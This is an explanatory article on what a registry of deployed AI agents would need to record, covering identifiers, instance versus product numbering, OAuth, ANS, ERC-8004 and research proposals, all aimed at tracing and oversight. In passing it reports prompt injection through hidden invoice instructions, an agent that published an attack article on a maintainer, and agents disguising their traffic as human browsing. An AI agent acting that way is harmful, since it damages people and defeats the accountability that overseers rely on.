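# What a registry of deployed AI agents would need to record

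## What is a registry of AI agents, and what would it be used for?

A registry of AI agents is a list of records, each of which links an agent's identifier to who made it, who runs it and who answers for it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. People already use agents to buy goods, file forms and change code. The main purpose of a registry is tracing, so that when an agent does something online that affects somebody else, that person should be able to find out which software did it and whom to contact.

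A firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which is part of the reason strangers will sign contracts with it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes this point and says that AI agents have no equivalent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) illustrate this gap in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that only seven published stable network details that a website could use to recognise them. Six produced traffic that imitated a person using the Chrome browser.

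### What an agent consists of, and who stands around it

In this invented example, five organisations are involved in one bookkeeping agent. Lab A trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. This makes it an open-weight model. Firm B downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on invoices and ledgers. This changes the model's weights and behaviour. Company C licenses B's version and builds a product around it. The product adds standing instructions in plain English, such as a rule to match every invoice to an order before paying. It adds tools, which are software the model can call, for reading email, writing to the ledger and sending payment orders to a bank. It also adds the code that gives the model its task, stores its memory and passes its commands to the tools. C runs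 all this on machines rented from cloud company D. Customer E, a small wholesaler, subscribes and connects its bank account.

A's model is the base model. A, B and C are all developers, but of different things, so it matters to say what each one developed. C is also the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, and E is the principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The bank is a service that the agent contacts. These roles depend on the contract. If E had installed C's product on its own account at D, E would be both operator and principal, and C might never see what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same roles. It gives the company that supplies the computers a separate role, partly because that company could help to oversee agents that people run for themselves.

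At the end of the month, the agent starts five copies of itself and gives each a batch of invoices. Every running copy is an instance, with its own task, memory and permissions. The five new copies are sub-agents of the original agent.

Real supply chains look like this too. Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two rounds of further training. The first used a mix of data that was mostly code. The second used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on coding tasks that imitated real sessions in Cursor's product. Cursor accessed Kimi through the platform of another company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). The launch announcement did not mention Kimi,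 an omission that a Cursor co-founder later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Even the companies inside such a chain see only part of it. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot that lets customers assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use these agents, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

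### Identifier, credential, fingerprint and record

A passport illustrates the difference between an identifier, a credential, a fingerprint and a record. The passport number is an identifier. It points to one person's file, but anyone can copy it onto a form, so it doesn't prove who filled in the form. The booklet is a credential, which its holder presents to support a claim and which is hard to forge. The traveller's face corresponds to a fingerprint, a trait by which a border guard could recognise someone who presented no papers. The file at the passport office, which contains the number, name and date of birth, is the record.

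For an agent, the identifier is a string of characters. The credential usually depends on a secret key that the agent uses to sign its messages. A fingerprint would be some measurable habit in what the model writes or does. It is easy to mistake an identifier for a credential. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, mention ORCID numbers, which point to individual researchers, but nobody can reliably check that the person quoting a number is the researcher it points to. An attacker can copy an AI system's identifier into a request just as easily. So even if every entry in a registry were accurate, a bank could still be unsure whether the agent contacting it matches any of them.

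### What people would use the record for

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identifiers as one of several shared systems outside the agents, much as traffic lights are outside the driver. An identifier could link to an agent's certificates, such as an auditor's statement about which tools it can access. It could help investigators after an incident, including by connecting sub-agents to the agent that started them. It could also let somebody act against one harmful agent without affecting others. Related papers propose further uses.

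| Use | Question | Field that holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to an incident | Have other services had trouble with this agent? | An identifier that stays the same across services, linked to past incidents |
| Linking sub-agents to their source | Which agent started this one? | Identifier of the parent instance |
| Acting against one harmful agent | Which running copy has to stop, and who can stop it? | Instance identifier, operator and host |
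| Contacting the responsible party | Who answers for this agent, and where can they be reached today? | Responsible person or organisation, with a working contact address |
| Recalling a faulty version | Which agents contain the faulty part? | Product version, model version and base model |
| Counting deployments | How many agents are active, and for how many people? | Status, operator and principal |

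One argument for a common identifier is that each service sees only its own part of an incident. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of a recommendation agent that malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading other sites. Each site can cancel the access token it issued or block a network address. But a token works at only one service, and network addresses change and may be shared by several users, so the agent continues elsewhere. With a common identifier, whoever runs the agent would receive complaints from all the sites, identified as being about the same agent. The paper acknowledges that the recipient might ignore them.

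Its example for sub-agents is a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to defraud people by phone, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, each of which places calls. If the telephone company stores every sub-agent's identifier with the call, and each identifier leads back to the original agent, the police can trace the calls to the user. The police could also trace network addresses through internet providers, and the paper acknowledges that identifiers might only save time here. A scammer could also pick an AI company that issues no identifiers, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) nonetheless calls for identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical sub-agents, so that investigators can attribute each action to one of them. There is a larger dispute about what to number, including whether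 copies that run for ten minutes should have their own records.

An agent's identifier could be used to act against that agent alone, much as an operating system uses a process ID to close one program while the others keep running. Staufer and colleagues found that some business agent platforms lack this control, so a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

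An incident from February 2026 shows why a registry would need to list a contact for each agent. An agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh turned the code down, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Nobody claimed the agent at first, and Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator later came forward anonymously, having left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

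A contact address would have let Shambaugh ask for a shutdown on the first day, but he still would not have known who decided on the attack. In a later post, he put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The address would also have been available only if the operator had registered, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous has good reason not to.

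Cars and toasters can be recalled because a serial number identifies the model and batch. To do the same for agents, a registry would need to record the model each agent runs on and any models that one was derived from. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 but didn't mention this in its announcement. If someone had found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5 that day, Cursor's customers would not have learned from the announcement that they might be affected. The product's name is often not enough to identify the model either. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among models from different providers, so two firms with the same product may be running different models. Most of the 30 rely mainly on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so one fault could turn up in many products.

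The simplest use of a registry may be to count agents, but counting identifiers alone would be misleading. Early in 2026 Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to the internet, and its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, says the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short script, and the site could not tell an agent from a person posting through one. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that a handful of operators could pass for a large, independent crowd. *Visibility into AI Agents* says societies should know, among other things, how far people rely on agents. To measure that, a statistician would need to find out whose agents they are and which are still active.

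What a record should contain therefore depends on its purpose. A recall doesn't require customers' names, and a list of model versions doesn't help someone who wants to complain right away. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that some problems don't require identifying the agent at all. A shop may need to know that an agent has authority to buy something, but this doesn't require the name of the person who gave that authority. Extra fields also put privacy at risk, since anyone who can connect an agent's errands may learn that its owner is ill or looking for another job.

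Registration requirements need not be the same for every agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiered registration, modelled on corporate law. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments rather than a universal duty, starting with agents that move large sums or contact people.

### The wrong payment

E's bookkeeping agent belongs in the group that moves money. Suppose that one of its five sub-agents sends 40,000 euros to an account that is not the supplier's. The bank sees a properly authorised order from E's account, sent from a machine at D. To find out what happened, and to keep it from happening again that afternoon, an investigator would need to know:

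- which of the six running copies sent the order, and which copy had started it;
- who can stop that copy, and whether the others are still making payments;
- what E had authorised, up to what sum and until what date, and how much of that authority the first agent passed on;
- which version of C's product was running, with which instructions and tools;
- which version of B's model it used, and which release from A that model came from;
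- whom to reach at C, at D and at E;
- what the sub-agent had read and done before it paid.

The fault could lie almost anywhere in the chain. A's model may misread certain account numbers, in which case every product built on it has the same defect. B's training data may have introduced an error. C's payment tool may have swapped two fields, or E may have typed the wrong account into its supplier list. Or a fraudster may have hidden instructions in the text of an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection, in which case every other component worked as its maker intended.

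The limits of E's authorisation also matter legally. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that the ordinary law of agency, which governs people who act for others, holds a principal liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid. The bank could use a record naming E to find out whom to call, but not to settle who bears the loss.

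A registry could hold most items on the list, because names, versions and grants of authority change slowly enough to be recorded. It could not hold the last item, which is what the sub-agent read before it paid. That will be in logs at C or D, if anyone kept them, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats such logging as a separate control from identifiers. For that part of the inquiry, the registry needs to show who holds the logs and which identifier to search them by.

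## What should receive the identifier: the model, the product, the running copy or the user?

In the bookkeeping example, a registry could number at least four things: B's model, C's product, the sub-agent that sent the 40,000 euros, or customer E. Suppose C has 1,000 customers like E, and each runs the agent once a month with five sub-agents. Numbering the product would create one record, numbering models would create two (A's release and B's fine-tuned version), and numbering customers would create 1,000. Numbering running copies would create 72,000 records a year (six copies per run, twelve runs, 1,000 customers), most of them for software that ran for a few minutes.

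| Unit | Records for C's business | Useful life | What an investigator could learn | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2, plus one per new release | Years, while anyone still runs the weights | Which other products may share the fault | A silent update by a company that hosts the model |
| Product | 1, with a version per update | Years | What the software was, and how to reach C | New model, instructions or tools |
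| Instance | 72,000 a year | Minutes or hours, plus the time an inquiry takes | Which copy paid, and which copy started it | A model swap during the run, or the end of the run |
| User (the principal) | 1,000 | As long as the customer exists | Whose authority the agent used, and its limits | A change in what the customer allows |

No single row is enough to trace the wrong payment. With a model record, the investigator could warn the other firms using B's model, but couldn't connect that model to an order at E's bank. With a customer record, the bank could confirm that E allows an agent to make payments, but couldn't tell the six copies apart.

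### The case for numbering instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues assign the identifier to the instance, which is roughly one chat session, made up of a user and a history of interaction. They define an ID as a container for an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any information that bears on that instance.

One reason to give each running copy its own identifier is that two copies of the same software can behave differently. One user may give harmful instructions, an attacker may hijack another user's copy, and a third copy may malfunction. A statement about the whole system has to hold for every user, whatever they type, so it can't describe what happened to one copy. Suppose six copies of an agent each process a batch of invoices for the same customer, and the fourth batch contains a fraudulent invoice with hidden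 instructions. Only the fourth copy reads it. All six share the same model, product and customer, so the bank would need an identifier for the individual copy to hold its payments and let the others through.

Attributes can describe an instance's behaviour (past incidents), properties (evaluation results), context (standing instructions and memory) or relationships (which instance created it, and which ones it created). They can also vary in scope, so a list of incidents might cover one instance, one user, one version of a system in hospitals, or every version of that system. For a first trial, the paper suggests only three attributes: a system card, the document a developer publishes about a system's abilities and risks; a database of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. Only the ancestor and descendant IDs need an identifier for each instance,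 since the other two attributes would fit just as well on a product record.

The paper also explains why existing tools don't identify individual copies. User accounts separate one user's activity from another's, but E's six copies would all work through E's account. A system card describes the software but doesn't identify anyone's copy of it.

Operators have little reason to issue IDs unless someone else asks for them. The paper predicts that governments, service providers and large companies will create this demand. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Service providers could offer plugins, which agents use more reliably than web pages, that work only with an ID. Anyone can write a plugin that skips the check, so a provider might also have to limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs. Large companies could avoid dealing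 with agents that lack IDs. The precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warn people about sites that lack it. Under the paper's proposal, agents without IDs could still use services.

The paper lists many limitations. Its proposal is for companies that run agents for users. For people who run their own agents, it suggests something like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, but leaves the details to later work. Companies can't detect every new instance, because a user could combine the outputs of two hosted agents in a private program. A user could also break the link between two sessions by pasting the old conversation into a new one. The attributes recorded with an ID may be wrong. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating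 the model's system card. People may ignore IDs or misread them. Services could use a long-lived ID to track a user across the web, as they do with cookies, and people who refuse IDs could be severely disadvantaged. The paper also advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker who copies one could get an innocent user accused.

### Does an OAuth client identifier name software or an instance?

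Engineers who work on OAuth have argued about the same choice for years. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. It lets software act on an account without the password, and each "client" that does so has an identifier. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth.

At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. According to Flanagan, they discussed whether a client identifier names a piece of software or a particular instance of it, a distinction that OAuth's designers have not always drawn precisely. Sub-agents make the question harder to avoid, because a service that a sub-agent contacts has to determine what information it needs about that sub-agent. Flanagan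 reports no decision. Minutes of an earlier session in June, published by the IETF (2026), include the note "Instance identifier separate from class identifier".

The two readings go back at least to a mailing-list exchange from May 2013. In *Client Instances of An Application*, Richer (2013) treated a client as one copy of the code, as seen by one server. The same app on two phones would be two clients with nothing to connect them, which Richer thought was fine because a user would approve each one. Phil Hunt of Oracle wanted all copies to share an identifier so that an administrator could cut off every copy of a faulty version. Richer asked who would issue that identifier, whether anyone would check it, and what would happen if somebody stole it.

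The registration standard that followed in 2015 allowed both. A passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lets a server give one client identifier to several instances "at its discretion". The standard also has an optional software identifier, which should stay the same across copies and updates, and an optional version field, which should change with each update.

Letting every copy register itself has gone badly. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes servers that collect thousands of records and have no safe rule for deleting them. If a server deletes records after a few hours without use, it breaks apps that people open only occasionally. If it waits until a client's last permission expires, records keep accumulating on a busy server. Clients also can't check whether their records still exist before sending users to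 log in, so many register again at every login.

The proposed remedy moves back towards identifying the product. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) uses a web address as the identifier, and the developer publishes the software's details there. According to Duende Software's *CIMD vs DCR*, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, now recommends this method over self-registration. It works best for software with a stable public address, which a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes doesn't need.

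But a shared identifier is not much help after an incident. In *client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness imagines an agent that uses valid permission from an employee called Alice to send 80,000 customer records to an outsider. The log shows that Alice gave permission and that the vendor's "planner-agent" made the call. It doesn't show which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call, or whether another copy had started that one. The vendor may have to choose between shutting down the agent for every customer and leaving the copy that sent the records running.

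McGuinness nevertheless opposes registering each instance. If 1,000 agents each start five sub-agents a day, they would create about 1.8 million registrations a year. A database could easily store them, but nobody could review them, and most would describe software that had already stopped. Services would also find it harder to recognize the product. A bank that has approved C's software wants to apply one policy to it, which is hard if every copy appears to be an unknown agent.

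### One identity for all of a person's agents

Taavi Kotka and Luukas Ilves, both former chief information officers of the Estonian government, base the identifier on the user. Kotka argues that a person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day, and needs one separate digital identity to entrust to all of them. Ilves develops this idea in *Built for Delegation* (2026), a commentary on Estonia's plan for official agent identities.

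Ilves compares an accountant with a bookkeeping agent. The accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, so the tax office can tell that she is not the owner, what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. If an agent does the same work, the tax office sees only the owner. Under the proposal, the owner would hold a second code for machines to use, in the same format as a personal code but visibly different. Any software the owner used, now or later, could act through this code within limits the owner set, so the code would not belong to any one agent.

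Ilves says companies might be able to hold such a code too. If E had one, the bank would know that a machine was paying and could refuse anything above E's limit. E could replace C's product next year and keep the same code. The code would be less useful once the 40,000 euros had gone, because all six copies would share it. Blocking it would also stop the five copies that weren't involved and every other agent that E uses.

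Kotka and Ilves have a good answer to whose authority an agent is using, but which copy used it is a separate question. E may need only one machine identity even when the bank needs to tell six copies apart.

### Linking the layers

A registry can avoid most of the conflict over scale by keeping lasting records for organisations, products and models, and leaving instance identifiers to whoever runs the agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a format that combines the two, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, in which the first part is the same for every copy.

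*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft rather than an adopted standard, keeps the client identifier with the registered platform. To get an access token, which is a temporary pass to a service, an instance presents signed evidence containing its own identifier. The evidence can also name the platform and the main model, and describe the machine. An "attester", usually the operator's own control system, signs it. If a sub-agent requests a token, the token lists both the sub-agent and the instance that started it.

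In the bookkeeping case, the bank's log could then show customer E, C's product, sub-agent four and its parent, the first agent. The registry would hold records for C, the product and the two models, and would note who may issue identifiers for C's instances. C would issue the 72,000 identifiers a year, and the registry would not need to store them.

This arrangement depends heavily on C assigning identifiers correctly. If C gave all six copies the same identifier, the bank couldn't tell them apart. If C reused an old identifier, the bank might block the wrong copy. McGuinness's draft forbids reuse and requires a unique value for each instance, but the server that issues the tokens can't verify from the evidence that C complies.

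The details can also be out of date. If C switches to another model, a token that names the old one stays valid until it expires, and a renewed token may repeat the old name. The field also covers only the main model, and an agent may send some of its work to others. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the problem of outdated details but require more frequent checks. They also let C stop an agent sooner. C can prevent a sub-agent from getting new tokens, but one that already holds a token valid for an hour could continue making payments for up to an hour, unless the bank checks with the issuer each time.

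Someone also has to keep the logs, because E may learn of the wrong payment only when the real supplier complains three weeks later, long after all six copies have stopped. If the fourth sub-agent ran at another AI company, the chain would depend on an agreement between that company and C, and the draft leaves that agreement to the two companies.

To protect privacy, however, McGuinness recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session, because a service can link everything done under one identifier. But an identifier that is ten minutes old has no track record for a bank to check, so the registry would have to attach past incidents to the product or the operator, at least for short-lived agents.

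### When a change needs a new record

Long-lived records need a rule for what happens when an agent changes. Chan and colleagues would issue a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes, and would link a fine-tuned system to its original. McGuinness's draft keeps the instance identifier when the model changes but requires fresh evidence. In a March discussion of Parecki and Smith's proposal, the contributor itsvs (2026) argued that versions with different capabilities should count as different clients, since old and new versions run side by side until everyone updates, but that a new logo alone should not make a version a different client. In 2013, Richer doubted that any global policy on versions would work, and pointed out that a server can't tell when a client has been upgraded.

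These positions are easier to reconcile if records and versions serve different purposes. A record should last as long as the same operator runs the same product, and its version should change whenever the agent's behaviour or powers might change.

| Change | Entry in the registry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model | New product version, linked to the new model's record | C moves to B's next model |
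| Fine-tuning | New model record, linked to the original | B trains A's model on invoices |
| New standing instructions | New product version | C drops the rule about matching orders |
| New tools | New product version, and fresh consent from the principal if powers grow | C adds payments to a product that only read invoices |
| New operator | New record, linked to the old one | E installs the product on its own account at D |
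| New logo or contact address | Correction to the existing record | C moves office |

An agent needs a new record when its operator changes, because the contact, the logs and the power to stop the agent all move to somebody else. C keeps all three when it only changes the model. If every model change created a new record, C could also escape a bad incident history by switching models. The registry should keep old versions readable, since the investigator needs to know what was running on the day of the payment, and some customers may still be running that version.

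Instances need a simpler rule. Chan and colleagues would keep an instance's identifier when a user reloads a saved session, because the session's history still affects what the instance does. If a session splits into two branches, or several instances combine into a new one, they would issue new identifiers linked to the old ones.

Some changes belong only in the instance's evidence or logs. Where customers can choose the model, the product version doesn't show which one was running, so each instance's evidence has to include it. E's request to process the March invoices is a task and doesn't create a new version of C's product. Neither does a change to the agent's memory, which may happen with every invoice it reads.

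## What do the agent registries built by industry record?

Most of the registries companies have built are directories. A developer lists an agent so that other software can find and connect to it, and a typical entry gives the agent's name, address and abilities. But in the bookkeeping example, the agent has already contacted the bank and made the wrong payment, so the bank instead needs to find the people behind the agent.

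### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification, hosted by the Linux Foundation, that builds an agent's name from a web domain. The specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, but GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, already runs a registry that uses them. An ANS name combines a version number with a domain, so version 2.3.0 of C's bookkeeping agent might be `v2.3.0.ledger.company-c.example`. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, registration would work roughly like this:

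1. C proves that it controls the domain by adding a code to the domain's public settings. If C bought the domain from GoDaddy, its customer account is enough.
2. C receives two certificates, which are signed files that link a name to a secret key. One is the ordinary kind that secure websites use. The other covers only version 2.3.0 of the agent.
3. New entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book, direct other software to the agent and its certificates.
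4. The registry adds the registration to a public log.

The log is the most useful part for an investigator. It records registrations, new versions, certificate renewals and changes of status. Nobody can edit or remove an entry without others noticing, because the log combines a hash of every entry (a short digital code that changes if the entry does) into one hash for the whole log. If the real supplier complained three weeks after the payment, the bank could still check whether version 2.3.0 was active on the payment date, even if C had since withdrawn it.

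C's entry might contain the following:

| Field | C's entry | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Version 2.3.0 at C's domain | Proof of control over the domain; C picks the version number |
| Owner and publisher | Company C | Proof of control over the domain |
| Description | Matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers | C's word |
| Address and protocol | Where and how other software can reach the agent | Domain records, which a monitor compares with the registration |
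| Tools | Email, ledger, bank payments | C's word |
| Permissions needed | Read email, write to the ledger, send payment orders | C's word |
| Status | Active | The public log |

The registry also logs a hash of the abilities C declares, so C can't change the declaration later without detection. But the hash doesn't show that the declaration was accurate.

The checks GoDaddy describes show only that whoever registered an agent controlled a domain. A fraudster who bought a domain resembling C's could pass them, so they don't support GoDaddy's claim that registration removes uncertainty about "who operates an agent or what it actually does". The ANS project itself claims only to establish identity, and says each application still has to decide what an agent may do.

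The bank could use the ANS name to trace the payment to C's domain and find the product version and its declared tools. It would not learn that the product runs on B's model, that B's model came from A, or which of the six copies sent the money.

The version number also doesn't reliably show when an agent has changed. Any change to the version or domain requires a new name, and the old name's certificate is revoked. That works well when C adds a tool and updates the number. But C decides what counts as a new version, so it could switch to B's next model, keep the number 2.3.0 and leave no trace in the log. Revocation is also a problem for customers who update late, because their agents would still be running under a name that is no longer valid.

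### Agent cards, tool servers and search

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google that agents use to exchange messages and tasks. Each agent's publisher keeps its record in an "agent card", a file at a standard address on the publisher's website that describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. The card is convenient for another agent looking for help with invoices, for example, but it is less reliable as evidence because whoever controls the website can change it or take it down after an incident.

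The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an official registry, but it lists servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It might include the program that C's agent uses to write to the ledger. That could help if the fault were in the tool, but an entry for a tool doesn't identify the agents that use it. Still, of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 20 supported MCP, while only six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

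*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a way to search all of these descriptions together. ARD was at version 0.91 in August 2026 and was still a proposal. The specification argues that developers can't install every useful agent by hand, and that language models can't read thousands of descriptions each time they need a tool. Under ARD, a publisher describes an agent or tool once, on its own domain, and search services index the description. These services can also consider who published the agent or tool, what rules it complies with and how people use it.

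ARD entries can include terms from other vocabularies, and a search service keeps the terms it doesn't recognise. This could matter for tracing because a regulator or trade group could define a field for the base model or an incident contact. Publishers could start using the field without waiting for a new version of ARD, though they would still need a reason to fill it in.

### Registration on a blockchain

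ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone who can pay a small transaction fee can register an agent. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as an extension of A2A, and it went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026.

Each registration creates a token, a unique digital item that its holder can sell or give away. The agent's identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry's address on it and a serial number. Whoever holds the token owns the entry and can let others manage it. The token points to a registration file. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* sets out most of the file's contents, and a later software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, adds two yes-or-no fields. Together they cover:

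- a name, description and image;
- services, meaning the addresses where others can reach the agent, such as a website, an A2A card or an MCP server;
- the agent's registrations on this and other blockchains;
- the ways in which others can judge it, such as client ratings or evidence from secure hardware;
- whether it accepts a particular kind of online payment, and whether it is active.

The file has a version field, but the examples in the standard fill it with the version of the protocol, such as A2A 0.3.0. If C registered its bookkeeping agent, an investigator could learn which version of A2A the agent used but not which version of the product it was.

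The owner is recorded as a blockchain address, which may not lead to a legal name. C could add some assurance by publishing a matching file on its website to show that the same party controls the website and the address. SATI's documentation describes this step as optional. Even with a correct file, the blockchain can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, according to Ethereum.

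Because ERC-8004 is open, researchers can examine every entry. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, most of which would be useless to an investigator.

| Blockchain | Registrations | No address for a file | Valid file | Valid file that lists a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 83% | 4% |
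| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 29% | 3% |

Overall, about 12,000 entries, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one way to reach the agent. Entries that still lack a file address are unlikely to gain one. Among agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain that added an address after registration, more than 90% did so within a day.

Many entries also came from bulk registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total, and 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Some bulk registration is innocent. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But the party that registered an agent may then have nothing to do with running it.

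Xiong and colleagues found usable text for 98,702 agents, but only 14,530 distinct descriptions, and the 50 most common covered 77% of those agents. On Ethereum, about a quarter of the agents with usable text had descriptions of something other than an agent.

Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, separately counted 1,172,447 registrations, of which 87,754 (7.5%) had a valid file that software could retrieve. More than half the entries in the three-blockchain study had a valid file, so the two counts probably use different tests. As with Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are active. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, also found that a small group of agents accounted for most of the evidence of real activity.

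ERC-8004 includes a system of ratings, but they don't make up for thin records because they don't measure any one thing and are easy to manipulate. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The deployed system also accepts enormous positive or negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. The median cost of a rating was under six cents on all three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of accounts. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings left.

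### What researchers would record

Two research proposals include more of what an investigator would need. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes an "agent card", a three-part set of facts attached to an agent's identifier. It is unrelated to the A2A file of the same name.

The part on the underlying system covers safety evaluations, past incidents and dependencies, including whether the model is a fine-tuned version of another. The part on the instance covers who or what created it, its tools and permissions, how long it will run and how easily a person can oversee it. It also distinguishes the goal the user set from the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. The part on people and organisations lists the user, the developers, the company that supplies the computers and the providers of tools the agent can use.

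For the wrong payment, such a card would show that the first agent created the fourth sub-agent, that the sub-agent had permission to send money, and that its model was derived from A's. If a fraudster had hidden instructions in an invoice, the difference between the two goals might be especially revealing, but somebody would have to notice the change in behaviour and record it.

The card's list of organisations has no entry for the company running the agent, even though Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator finding the card after a complaint and asking that company to investigate the agent or shut it down. C would appear because it also built the product, but if another firm ran C's product for E, that firm might not appear.

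A full card would also be intrusive because it could list everyone the agent had dealt with, which for a bookkeeping agent means E's suppliers and staff. The paper recommends collecting more information only where the agent's activity carries more risk.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "Agent ID" that would record the agent's creator, deployer, owner and controller separately. "Zero trust" means that a service checks every request, even from software it already knows. The ID would also list the agent's permitted tools, intended tasks, known limitations and status (active, suspended, revoked or archived). Each running copy would have its own ID, linked to its parent's, as in *IDs for AI Systems*. Outside organisations would sign credentials for particular claims, such as compliance with a regulation. Huang and colleagues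 have published demonstration code.

The Agent ID's most distinctive field is a hash of the model's weights and the software version. If B sent C a slightly different model under the same name, the hash would change even if the version number stayed at 2.3.0, so anyone comparing the two records would know the model was different.

However, someone has to compute the hash from the actual weights. C could do so if B gave it a copy of the model, but a company that rents access to a closed model would have to trust the provider's hash. The hashes also wouldn't show that B fine-tuned its model from A's, because the two would be completely different. The Agent ID has fields for dependencies and training that could record the link, but both are optional.

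### What outsiders can find out

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, shows what a record looks like when independent researchers fill it in. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates and then applied several tests. An agent had to:

- work with little supervision, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls by itself;
- be able to change things in its environment, and to handle varied tasks;
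- be available to the public and usable without programming skills;
- attract enough interest (10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or come from a company worth at least $1 billion or a developer prominent in AI safety and transparency initiatives.

Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. The qualifying tests pick out influential products, and C's bookkeeping agent would fail them because it does only one kind of work.

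The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, 1,350 in all. These facts covered the developer's legal name and place of incorporation, the model, tools, approval rules, stop controls and safety testing. Seven people each researched particular kinds of information, and at least one colleague reviewed each answer. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

Researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. Most of the gaps concerned safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Safety entries were missing most often for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Some of these tests may have been run but not published.

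Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with answers recorded for all eight safety questions. Its entry lists the developer as Anthropic, PBC, incorporated in Delaware. It lists the model as any Claude model the user chooses, so even the best-documented agent in the index isn't tied to a single model.

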